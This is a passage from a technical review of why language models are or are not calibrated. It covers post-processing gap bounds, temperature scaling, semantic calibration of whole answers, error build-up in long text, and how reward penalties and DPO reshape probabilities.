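$$\text{pGap}(f) = \mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2] - \min_{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}[(y - \kappa(f(x)))^2]$$

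To measure calibration they use the smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big]$$

Here *y* − *f*(*x*) is the error of a single prediction, and η gives it a weight between −1 and 1 that depends only on the prediction and varies gradually with it. If the model is calibrated, the errors at each prediction average to zero, so the weighted average is zero for every η. If the model always says 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, a weight of −1 gives 0.1, the full gap between confidence and accuracy. The smooth calibration error has no bins and doesn't jump when a confidence value changes slightly. It is never larger than the ECE without bins, but it can be much smaller when nearby predictions have errors in opposite directions, as with the model that says 0.49 and 0.51, where it is 0.0049.

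The central theorem is that, for any model and any distribution of data,

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

The proof expands a square. After an adjustment η, the expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f - \eta)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-f)\,\eta] + \mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$$

so the adjustment saves 2E[(*y* − *f*)η] − E[η²]. The first term is at most 2 smCE, by the definition of smCE, and the second can only reduce the saving. No adjustment can therefore save more than 2 smCE, which proves the upper bound.

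For the lower bound, let η be any permitted weighting, let β = E[(*y* − *f*)η], and let the adjustment be βη. This adjustment reduces the expected squared loss by 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η never exceeds 1 in size. Clipping any adjusted predictions that fall below 0 or above 1 only moves them closer to the outcome. The best weighting makes β equal to smCE, so some adjustment reduces the loss by at least smCE².

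In the example of the 1,000 questions, the squared loss is 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25 when the model says 0.7, and 0.24 when it says 0.6. The post-processing gap is 0.01 and smCE is 0.1, so the lower bound holds exactly. The model that says 0.49 and 0.51 almost reaches the upper bound:

| Model | smCE | Lower bound | pGap | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.7, right 60% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
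| Says 0.49 when the outcome is no, 0.51 when it is yes | 0.0049 | 0.00002 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 |

Both bounds are therefore as tight as they can be, but they are far apart. A gap of 0.01 is compatible with any smCE from 0.005 to 0.1. Guaranteeing an smCE of at most 0.05 requires a gap of at most 0.0025.

### Cross-entropy and logits

SFT uses cross-entropy, which requires a modified definition of the gap. Suppose a model predicts almost 0 for events with a true probability of 0.1 and almost 1 for events with a true probability of 0.9. Its smCE is only about 0.05, but its cross-entropy grows without limit as its predictions approach 0 and 1, and so does the amount by which post-processing could reduce it.

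Błasiok and colleagues solve this by adjusting the log-odds, which machine-learning researchers call the logit. A network with a yes-or-no output computes a logit first and converts it to a probability in its last step, so added layers would normally act on the logit too. The permitted adjustments change the logit by at most 4, and they still vary gradually. The weights in the calibration error now depend on the logit as well, and may vary at most a quarter as fast as it does. With these definitions,

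$$2\,\text{smCE}_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \text{pGap}_{\text{logit}} \le 4\,\text{smCE}_{\text{logit}}$$

and the ordinary smCE is never larger than the logit version.

Correcting 0.7 to 0.6 moves the logit from 0.85 to 0.41 and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.696 to 0.673 nats, a saving of about 0.023. The logit version of smCE is again 0.1, so by the theorem the saving must be between 0.02 and 0.4. For the logistic curve, one permitted adjustment sets every logit between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero and doubles the slope outside that range. This lowers the loss from 0.424 to about 0.38, so logistic regression fails the restricted condition as well as the exact one.

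Rearranging the left half of the inequality gives

$$\text{smCE} \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{pGap}_{\text{logit}}}{2}}$$

This bound has the same form as the one from Pinsker's inequality, but the quantity under the root is only the part of the excess loss that post-processing could remove. Anyone with the model's probabilities and some labelled test data can estimate that part, even when the full excess is unknown. If a model has an excess loss of 0.5 nats but post-processing could remove only 0.005 nats, its smCE is at most 0.05, while Pinsker's inequality gives a limit of 0.5.

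### Temperature scaling as a test

The simplest way to look for an easy improvement is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number *T*, the temperature. This raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and temperatures below 1 spread them apart. Błasiok and colleagues describe the standard practice as training the model first, then choosing the post-processing function that minimises cross-entropy on held-out data.

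Developers use temperature scaling to repair miscalibrated models, but the fitted temperature also shows whether a model needed repair. If a temperature other than 1 lowers the loss on new data, an easy improvement was available, so the model was not locally loss-optimal. For the model that assigns probability 0.7 and is right 60% of the time, the best temperature is about 2.1, which lowers the loss by the full 0.023 nats. Developers should fit the temperature on one part of the held-out data and test it on another, because the best temperature for any finite sample will lower the loss on that sample at least slightly.

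Differentiating the loss gives a version of the test that needs no fitting. At *T* = 1, the rate at which the average loss changes with 1/*T* equals the average loss minus the average entropy of the model's predictions. This entropy is the average loss the model would have if its probabilities were right. If changing the temperature can't lower the loss, the average loss must therefore equal the average entropy. In the example, the loss is 0.696, which is higher than the 0.611 entropy of a 70/30 prediction, so the model is overconfident and raising the temperature lowers the loss.

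A model can pass this test and still be miscalibrated, because temperature scaling is only one kind of post-processing. Suppose a model assigns yes a probability of 0.7 on half of its inputs, where the true frequency of yes is 0.8, and 0.3 on the other half, where it is 0.4. Every prediction is 0.1 too low. A higher temperature would move 0.3 closer to 0.4 but 0.7 further from 0.8, and a lower temperature would do the reverse. The best temperature is exactly 1, even though correcting the predictions would reduce the loss by about 0.024 nats. Platt scaling, which fits both a multiplier for the logits and a constant to add to them, would correct this model completely.

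If a developer applies temperature scaling before release, the released model's calibration is weak evidence of how the earlier training affected it. The useful measurement for SFT is how much fitting a temperature lowers the loss of a model that no one has yet recalibrated.

### Rescaling all the likely answers at once

Kalai and colleagues apply a related argument to pretraining, with one adjustable number and any number of possible texts. They define *A* as the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers. If the question is someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates, so *A* contains the dates to which the model gives a probability above 1/364. Their measure of miscalibration, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability of *A* under the model, *p̂*(*A*), and its total probability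 under the training distribution, *p*(*A*).

Now multiply the probability of every text in *A* by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The new loss is

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\log s + \log\big(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

The middle term is the reduction in loss from making the texts in *A* more likely, and the last term is the increase from rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. The derivative at *s* = 1 is *p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*), so its absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in *s* lowers the loss. For example, if the model gives *A* a total of 0.7 and the training distribution gives it 0.6, the derivative is 0.1. The best *s* is about 0.64, which brings the total down to 0.6 and lowers the loss by 0.023 nats, as in the yes-or-no example.

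Kalai and colleagues conclude that local optimisation should make δ small for any class of language models that can approximate this rescaling. But a small δ is only a weak form of calibration. It covers a single threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole range of confidence, and a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero. When Kalai and colleagues add prompts to the argument, they rescale the answers to each prompt separately but use one value of *s* for all prompts. A model can then put too much probability on likely answers to some prompts and too little on others, and still have a δ of zero.

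### Why training might remove the easy improvements

The theorem implies that a trained network's calibration depends on whether simple post-processing could still lower its loss. Błasiok and colleagues give three reasons to think that it couldn't.

A few extra layers can carry out any gradual adjustment to a model's predictions. If such an adjustment would noticeably lower the test loss, the developers of a leading model could add the layers, train again and get a better model. The authors expect developers to have already taken such gains. That is a guess about what developers do and how well their training works, but the authors also prove a formal version. Their algorithm finds the best model of a given size, then the best model that is larger by enough to include a post-processing step. It repeats this with increasing sizes until the larger model improves the squared loss by no more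 than α. The resulting model has a post-processing gap of at most α and an smCE of at most √α. With α = 0.01, the algorithm stops after at most 100 enlargements with an smCE of at most 0.1. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the best possible model of every size, which nobody can do for large networks.

In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove that for most network sizes, a network with nearly the lowest squared loss for its size is calibrated overall and within every sufficiently large group of inputs that a much smaller network can identify. If the network is miscalibrated by γ on such a group, attaching the smaller network as a correction lowers the loss by at least γ². So if the original network was the best of its size, the lowest achievable loss must drop by at least γ² when the size increases by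 that small amount. This can't happen very often, because the squared loss lies between 0 and 1. For groups that a 100-node network can identify, and with γ just above 0.1, the guarantee can fail for at most 10,200 network sizes. They stress that their results concern what networks can represent and don't currently apply to specific training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training networks in small steps.

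The second reason involves regularisation, which means adding a penalty for complexity to the loss. Suppose training finds the model *f\** that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2] + \lambda\,\mu(f)$$

where μ measures complexity, for instance by the number of layers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Błasiok and colleagues assume that post-processing any model in the class gives another model in the class, and that it adds at most 1 to the complexity. Under these conditions, their Claim 5.1 states that the post-processing gap of *f\** is at most λ and its smCE is at most √λ.

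Post-processing *f\** with any permitted κ gives a model that was also available to the training procedure, so its penalised loss can't be lower than that of *f\**. The new model's penalty is at most λ larger, so its squared loss can be at most λ lower. With λ = 0.0001, for example, smCE is at most 0.01.

Claim 5.1 is a theorem, but its connection to real training is a conjecture. Developers don't minimise this penalised loss over all networks. Some theorists believe that stochastic gradient descent favours simple networks as if it were minimising such a loss. This idea is known as implicit regularisation, but they haven't identified the penalty. If the idea is right and the penalty grows only slightly under post-processing, Claim 5.1 would explain why trained networks are calibrated.

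The last reason is about gradient descent. Changing a deep network so that it computes κ(*f*(*x*)) instead of *f*(*x*) may need only a simple weight update. If that update would lower the loss, gradient descent has probably made it by the end of training. The authors have no proof of this and call the conjecture "informal and speculative".

Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar assumption for language models. They call a change easy if the model can learn it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They assume that pretraining leaves no easy changes that would lower the loss, and they extend their prediction of calibration to SFT because it also uses cross-entropy. That extension needs more support than the original claim because SFT is much shorter than pretraining. In the earlier example, the true frequency was 0.7 and the model began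 fine-tuning at 0.99, but ten updates brought it only to 0.88. If training stopped there, post-processing could still lower the loss by 0.11 nats. SFT may start from a calibrated base model and keep it calibrated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short round of SFT will calibrate a model that starts out miscalibrated.

### More labels, finite data and unseen questions

The bounds from Błasiok and colleagues apply only to yes-or-no outcomes, so they cover self-evaluation but not multiple-choice questions or free text. Nakkiran and colleagues prove an equivalence for any number of outcomes. In their version, an adjustment adds some amount to the log-probability of each outcome. A model is locally loss-optimal for a suitable family of adjustments exactly when its errors average to zero under every weighting in that family. The temperature test, which compares loss and entropy, is a special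 case. They also use this equivalence to extend the argument to the meanings of whole answers.

When there are many labels, Nakkiran and colleagues expect training to calibrate the probability of the top answer, because the adjustments involved depend on only one number. Calibrating the full list of probabilities at once would require that no adjustment in a far larger family could lower the loss, and they don't think a model could learn all of those adjustments from a realistic amount of data.

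Local loss optimality also depends on the distribution of questions. Suppose half of the questions are trivia and half are mathematics, and that among answers marked 0.7, 60% are right on trivia and 80% on mathematics. Over the whole mixture, 70% are right, so no post-processing of the 0.7 can lower the loss. For the model to be calibrated on each subject, adjustments that also depend on the subject must be unable to lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is plausible when the model can easily tell the subjects apart, as it can with trivia and mathematics.

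Another limit is that Błasiok and colleagues define the gap over the whole population of inputs, while developers train on a finite sample. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, bound the difference between a model's smCE on its training data and its smCE on the population. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and grows with the complexity of the model class. They also prove that several training methods reach a small population smCE, including gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer. They analyze these networks in two settings. In one, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. In the other, which uses a particular choice of network width, halving the error takes four times as much data.

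These results don't explain how a network could be calibrated when it predicts a probability of 0.7. Futami and Nitanda assume for networks that some function separates the yes examples from the no examples with a margin. They then prove that training drives each prediction towards its label, so the network ends up nearly certain and nearly always right. This is a form of calibration, but it doesn't cover the uncertain cases that matter for deciding which answers to check. Their result for boosted decision trees doesn't need the margin, but it needs deeper trees than developers normally use.

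The condition concerns the loss on new data, but training directly lowers only the loss on the training data. Suppose a network memorises its training labels and gives each a probability of 0.99. It is right essentially every time on the training data, so post-processing can lower the loss there by almost nothing. If it also assigns 0.99 to its answers on new questions but is right on only 70% of them, changing those predictions to 0.7 would lower the loss by 0.78 nats per question. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why image classifiers from around 2017, which developers trained to fit small datasets almost perfectly, were poorly calibrated. Newer models train on so much data that lowering the training loss has nearly the same effect as lowering the test loss.

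Nakkiran and colleagues add an explanation based on when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue while the test loss gets worse. SFT, like the training of older image classifiers, makes repeated passes over a small dataset, so the amount of data and the length of training matter in fine-tuning experiments. Keeping the version with the lowest held-out loss at least selects for the quantity in the theorem, but a developer who keeps the most accurate version may have chosen a model whose loss would fall with just a change of temperature.

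## Theory: from next-token probabilities to confidence in whole answers

When a model answers in its own words, no single token's probability gives its confidence in the answer. Different wordings of the same answer split its probability, as with the earlier replies naming Sinclair Lewis. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that a correct answer can therefore score lower than a wrong one.

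A model can have calibrated token probabilities and still be overconfident about its answers, because calibration is an average over many predictions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 2,000 tokens. Half of them are matters of style, such as how to open the sentence, and match the reference text 80% of the time. The other half name the answer and match the reference text 60% of the time. Overall, 70% of the tokens match, so the token probabilities are calibrated, but the model is overconfident by 0.1 about its answers.

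### Sorting answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues handle different wordings with a function *B* that takes a question and a reply and assigns the reply to one of *K* classes. If the classes are meanings, "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into the same class. The function turns the language model into a classifier, whose probability for class *k* on question *x* is the total probability of all the replies in that class:

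$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z|x)$$

The classifier's prediction is the class with the largest total, *k\**, and its confidence is that total. The prediction is right if the reference answer *y* falls in the same class. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every confidence level *v*,

$$\Pr[B_x(y) = k^* \mid \pi_x(k^*) = v] = v$$

In the earlier Nobel Prize example, the model gave Sinclair Lewis a total probability of 0.80 over all wordings, so its semantic confidence is 0.80. That number applies to the most common answer, not to the 20% of replies that name Upton Sinclair. The definition doesn't require their total probability of 0.20 to be calibrated.

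*B* can also sort replies by their first letter, their length or their language, and a model may be calibrated for one of these functions and not for another. If *B* sorts replies to a multiple-choice test by the letter chosen, the definition reduces to ordinary calibration. The sorting also has to be accurate. Nakkiran and colleagues use a language model to judge whether short answers such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" agree. If the judge treated these as different, it would split one answer's probability between them and make the model being tested look less confident than it is.

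### Local loss optimality for whole answers

The binary theorem linked calibration to having no easy way to reduce the loss. To extend it to whole answers, Nakkiran and colleagues consider changes that multiply the probability of every reply in the top class by the same factor, *e*^τ, and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. τ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the model's confidence. For example, one such change would make every reply in the top class less likely on questions where the confidence is 0.7, and leave the probabilities unchanged on all other questions.

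Their Theorem 7 states that a model is perfectly calibrated on the classes of *B* if and only if no change in this family lowers its expected cross-entropy. The theorem holds for any model, any *B* and any distribution of questions.

They derive it from a more general result, but a short calculation is enough for this family. Take all the questions on which the model has confidence *v*, and let *a* be the fraction on which its top answer is right. The change alters the average loss on these questions by

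$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log(1 - v + v e^{\tau}) - a\tau$$

At τ = 0, the slope of this curve is *v* − *a*. If confidence and accuracy differ, moving τ slightly in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the curve is convex, no other τ gives a lower loss.

Kalai and colleagues used the same formula for pretraining, with a factor *s* in place of *e*^τ. But τ can differ at every confidence level, so errors at different levels can't cancel out.

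In the earlier example of 1,000 questions answered with 0.7 confidence, 600 of them correctly, the best factor is about 0.64. The saving is the same as for a yes-or-no outcome, because only the total for the top class matters. On the Nobel Prize question, the model might give these probabilities to four possible replies:

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Sinclair Lewis" | 0.40 | 0.34 |
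| "It was Sinclair Lewis" | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "Upton Sinclair" | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| "It was Upton Sinclair" | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The relative probabilities of the two wordings for Lewis stay the same, as do those for Upton Sinclair. The change raises the loss on this question, because Lewis is the right answer. It still lowers the average loss, because the top answer is wrong on 400 of the other questions and the model can't distinguish those questions from the rest.

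Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that a model that is nearly locally loss-optimal is nearly calibrated. For the changes described here, the bound has the same form as for yes-or-no outcomes, however long the answers are.

### Making the change one token at a time

A language model can change the probability of a complete answer only by changing its next-token probabilities, starting with the first token. Theorem 10 gives the adjustment for each token.

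Let *g* be the probability that the reply will end up in the top class, given the question, the text so far and the candidate token. To carry out the change, the model multiplies the candidate's original probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g$$

and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, *e*^τ is 0.64, so the weight is 1 − 0.36*g*:

| First token | Original probability | *g* | Weight | New probability |
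|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sinclair" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| "It" | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| "Upton" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The token "It" doesn't name anyone, but replies that start with it name Lewis three quarters of the time. The model therefore has to make "It" slightly less likely. The right amount depends on how the sentence will probably end, so the model must already be able to predict that. After "It was", the model applies the same rule and lowers the probability of "Sinclair" from 0.75 to 0.66. Multiplying the new token probabilities gives exactly the new probabilities of the four replies.

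A very small circuit can compute the formula, but it needs *g* as an input. Calculating *g* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. The change is therefore easy to represent only if the model already has a good estimate of *g* at each point in the reply.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a testable condition. They expect a model trained with cross-entropy to be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own replies will be distributed over the possible answers. The model must be able to predict that it will name Lewis about 70% of the time, but it doesn't have to be able to identify the right answer.

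To test whether this is easy, they sample 50 replies to each question and reduce each reply to a short answer. They then use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to make the model produce those short answers immediately. The condition holds if the adapted model's distribution of answers comes close to the original model's. The test doesn't use any correct answers, so it can predict whether a model will be calibrated before anyone grades its replies. In a trial with Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics, the models that passed were also well calibrated.

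Separate evidence suggests that models have some of this information in advance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that simple probes of a model's internal state, taken before it wrote the first token, could predict how widely its answers would vary in meaning. But this spread is only part of what the condition requires. The adjustment also depends on which answer each token leads to, and a model could be equally unsure about two questions while favouring a different answer on each.

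The full argument has four steps, and Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only one of them completely:

| Step | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A model is calibrated on meanings exactly when no change in the family lowers its loss | Proved | Theorem 7 |
| Training leaves no easily learned change that would lower the loss | Assumed | A related theorem from Błasiok and colleagues about yes-or-no outcomes |
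| The changes are easy to learn if the model can estimate *g* throughout its reply | Partly proved | Theorem 10, which covers representing the changes but not learning them |
| Predicting the distribution of answers from the question alone is a good enough test | Heuristic | Experiments |

The assumption about training is least likely to hold for SFT, because a short SFT run could end before the model learns an easy improvement, even if it can predict its own answers perfectly.

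### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that base models will be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a full sentence. The wording shouldn't matter, as long as the model can predict the answer it will give. Size and accuracy shouldn't matter either, because a small, inaccurate model can spread its probability over many answers and be right as rarely as its low confidence implies. The prediction also covers SFT, because it too uses cross-entropy. Their measurements of base models and one SFT model broadly agree with the prediction.

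A model trained on mistaken answers would still be calibrated to the mistakes, and calibration still requires questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because they don't consider it typical of that data.

The theory doesn't predict calibration for models trained with RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Theorem 7 still applies to these models, but their training doesn't minimise cross-entropy, so there may still be changes to the trained model that would lower it. The theory doesn't predict miscalibration either, since a preference-tuned model could still be calibrated, for example if tuning barely changed its probabilities.

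The third prediction concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the work, and by then it is too late to adjust its confidence. If the reasoning has just arrived at 72, almost all the probability is on "72", and any other number would contradict the steps above it. The model would have to adjust its confidence earlier, when it chooses between steps that lead to different answers, but it can't yet tell where each step leads. Chain-of-thought reasoning is useful because it lets the model reach answers it couldn't have predicted.

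The theory doesn't predict whether a model that reasons this way will be overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 40% of its solutions to a problem, and the mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. The correct number is still the most common answer, with a confidence of only 0.6. If this happens on every problem, the top answer is always right and the model is underconfident by 0.4. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern in base models on school mathematics.

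Other evidence fits the last two predictions less well. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that agreement between sampled final answers was well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, even after long reasoning. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration under certain conditions but doesn't rule it out otherwise. But it suggests that failing those conditions is a poor guide to which models will be miscalibrated.

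### How errors build up in long text

Long replies have another problem. In training, the model predicts each token after text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. A model can therefore have a low loss on human text and still produce long replies that look very different from human text.

Braverman and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. A model is entropy-calibrated if the average entropy of its own replies equals its average loss on human ones:

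$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{model}}[-\log p(z|x)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}[-\log p(y|x)]$$

The temperature test also compared loss with entropy, but it measured both on the same real data. Here the entropy is measured on text the model generated, so a model can pass the temperature test and fail this one.

Braverman and colleagues give an example of how badly it can fail. A hypothetical model writes perfectly, except that before each token it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. On human text, this flaw adds only about 0.001 nats per token to the model's loss. But by the end of a 1,000-token reply, the model has switched 63% of the time, and on average about 37% of the tokens in a reply are random. If ordinary text has an entropy of 3 nats per token and the vocabulary contains 50,000 words, the average entropy of the model's replies is nearly 6 nats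 per token, almost double that of ordinary text.

The possible error grows with length, as in the earlier bound for whole answers. If the excess loss per token is ε, by step *t* the entropy can differ from the loss by an amount that grows roughly as √(ε*t*).

Short passages are much safer. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove that minimising next-token loss can produce a model whose next *k* tokens are almost impossible to tell from real text for any checking program up to a given size. The proof resembles the argument about easy improvements. If a program could tell the model's text from real text, its output could be used to adjust the model and lower its loss. The size of the model needed grows with *k* but doesn't depend on the length of the document. The theorem covers recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind most current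 language models, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size it tries. It also starts each passage from real text. Tested this way on 20-token passages, the model that switches to random words would look nearly perfect, because it has only a 2% chance of switching within each passage.

Researchers disagree about how much of the drift is caused by next-token training itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) attributes it to factors such as the model's architecture, the data or the optimisation, which make it hard to keep the error on whole texts small, and not to a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers models that can't represent the true distribution. It finds that they could in principle avoid the build-up of errors, but that efficient algorithms can only reduce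 it to a limited extent.

Cao and colleagues propose that rare tokens cause some of the drift. In their simplified model, a generator goes off course after producing a token that it saw only once in training. They assume that the *i*-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^α, and show that the chance of producing a token seen only once then shrinks with the number of training tokens *m* as

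$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For a collection of human-written stories, the measured α was about 1.11, so ten times as much data would lower the chance by about a fifth. For code, α was 1.5, and the same increase would lower it by more than half. The entropy calibration error of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models fell as model size increased, at roughly the predicted rates, but three datasets are too few to establish the relationship.

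A simple formula removes the mismatch. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every complete text to the same power, rescale, and choose the power that gives the lowest loss. The resulting model is entropy-calibrated, and its loss is no higher than before. Adjusting this one number would therefore lower the loss of a model that drifts. But the rescaling involves every possible text, so it is hard to carry out token by token, and the change may be hard to learn even though it has only one adjustable number.

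Cao and colleagues prove that a step-by-step correction could also work without raising the loss. It adjusts each candidate token according to the entropy the rest of the text would have if the model chose that token. Like the adjustment in Theorem 10, this requires the model to predict where a token will lead. They assume that one can train accurate predictors of future entropy, and they call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

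Developers instead use cruder methods, such as sampling at a lower temperature, which reduce the entropy but raise the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning has the same effect, and that the largest tuned models had too little entropy. They compared base models with released instruction-tuned versions, so their results don't separate the effect of SFT from that of any later preference tuning.

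## Theory: what reward and preference objectives do to probabilities

Cross-entropy depends on the probability a model gave to the target output, whereas the usual reward in reinforcement learning depends only on the output the model sampled. A model that names Sinclair Lewis gets the same reward whether it gave that answer a probability of 0.7 or 0.99. But at 0.99 it names Lewis more often and gets more reward on average, so training keeps pushing the probability up.

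### Rewards for being right

In their reinforcement learning runs, Xie and colleagues gave self-evaluation a reward of 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for an incorrect one. Let *p* be the share of right answers among those the model can't tell apart, and let *q* be the probability that it says "Yes". The model earns the reward by saying "Yes" to a right answer or "No" to a wrong one, so the expected reward is

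$$R(q) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q$$

This is linear in *q*, so the best *q* is 1 if *p* is above 0.5 and 0 if *p* is below 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, the honest *q* of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.52, while always saying "Yes" gives 0.6. The formula is the improper linear score again.

The error goes in both directions. If 60% of the answers are right, the best model is overconfident by 0.4, and if 40% are right, it is underconfident by 0.4. (On trivia questions, Xie and colleagues did see confidence jump from near 0 to near 1 at an accuracy of about 50%.)

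Rewards on the answers themselves work similarly. Suppose option A is right on 70% of a set of questions that the model can't distinguish, and option B is right on the other 30%. Sampling A and B in those proportions gives the right answer 58% of the time, and always choosing A gives it 70%. A model that always chooses A is more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but its confidence of 1 is too high by 0.3. If the model can tell which questions have A as the answer, it can be both certain and right.

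### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the trained model to a reference model. The reference is normally the model before reinforcement learning, often straight after SFT. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty preserves variety in the model's output and keeps it close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

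For self-evaluation, let *q*₀ be the reference model's probability of "Yes". Setting the derivative of the penalised reward to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{\beta}\right)$$

Xie and colleagues used β = 0.001. At *p* = 0.51, the exponential is then e²⁰, or about 485 million, so a reference probability of 0.51 becomes 0.999999998. A larger β softens this. The table shows the optimal probability of "Yes" when the reference model is perfectly calibrated, so that *q*₀ = *p*:

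| Share of answers that are right | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A strong penalty preserves the reference model's calibration but does not improve it. If the reference model assigns a probability of 0.99 to answers that are right 60% of the time, training with β = 10 leaves that probability at 0.99.

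The optimum also preserves order: in every column, a higher share of right answers gives a higher probability, even where rounding hides the difference. In principle, then, the AUROC doesn't change and post-processing could recover the original probabilities, but a computer may round values this close to 1 to the same number.

The solution for any number of possible answers has the same form. At the optimum, the quantity *r*(*y*) − β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) must be equal for every answer *y*, where *r* is the reward, π the trained model and π₀ the reference. If it weren't, moving a little probability from an answer with a low value to one with a high value would improve the total. Solving for π gives

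$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes it as tilting the reference model by the reward. Replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so "Sinclair Lewis" and "It was Sinclair Lewis" rise by the same factor. Nakkiran and colleagues' adjustments also multiply a whole class of replies by one factor, but they choose the factor that lowers cross-entropy. Here the reward and β set it.

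Researchers disagree about how well the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, every answer with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This guarantee is weak because a nonzero probability can be as small as two in a billion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

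*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small β is especially risky when the model can't represent the exact optimum. Suppose training can reach only two models. The first is right 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference. The second is right 96% of the time but has lost nearly all its variety, and its divergence is 5. With β = 0.001, their penalised rewards are 0.9499 and 0.955, so training favours the second model. With any β above about 0.002, the first would have the higher penalised reward.

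### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

They rearrange the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the trained model, as *r* = β log(π*/π₀) + β log *Z*. Both responses answer the same prompt, so *Z* cancels from the difference, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected response *y*₋, the loss is

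$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-\beta h}\big), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi(y_-)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_-)}$$

where *h* measures how far the ratio between the two probabilities has grown since the start of training.

If a share *s* of people prefer the first response and the rest prefer the second, the expected loss is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio by

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

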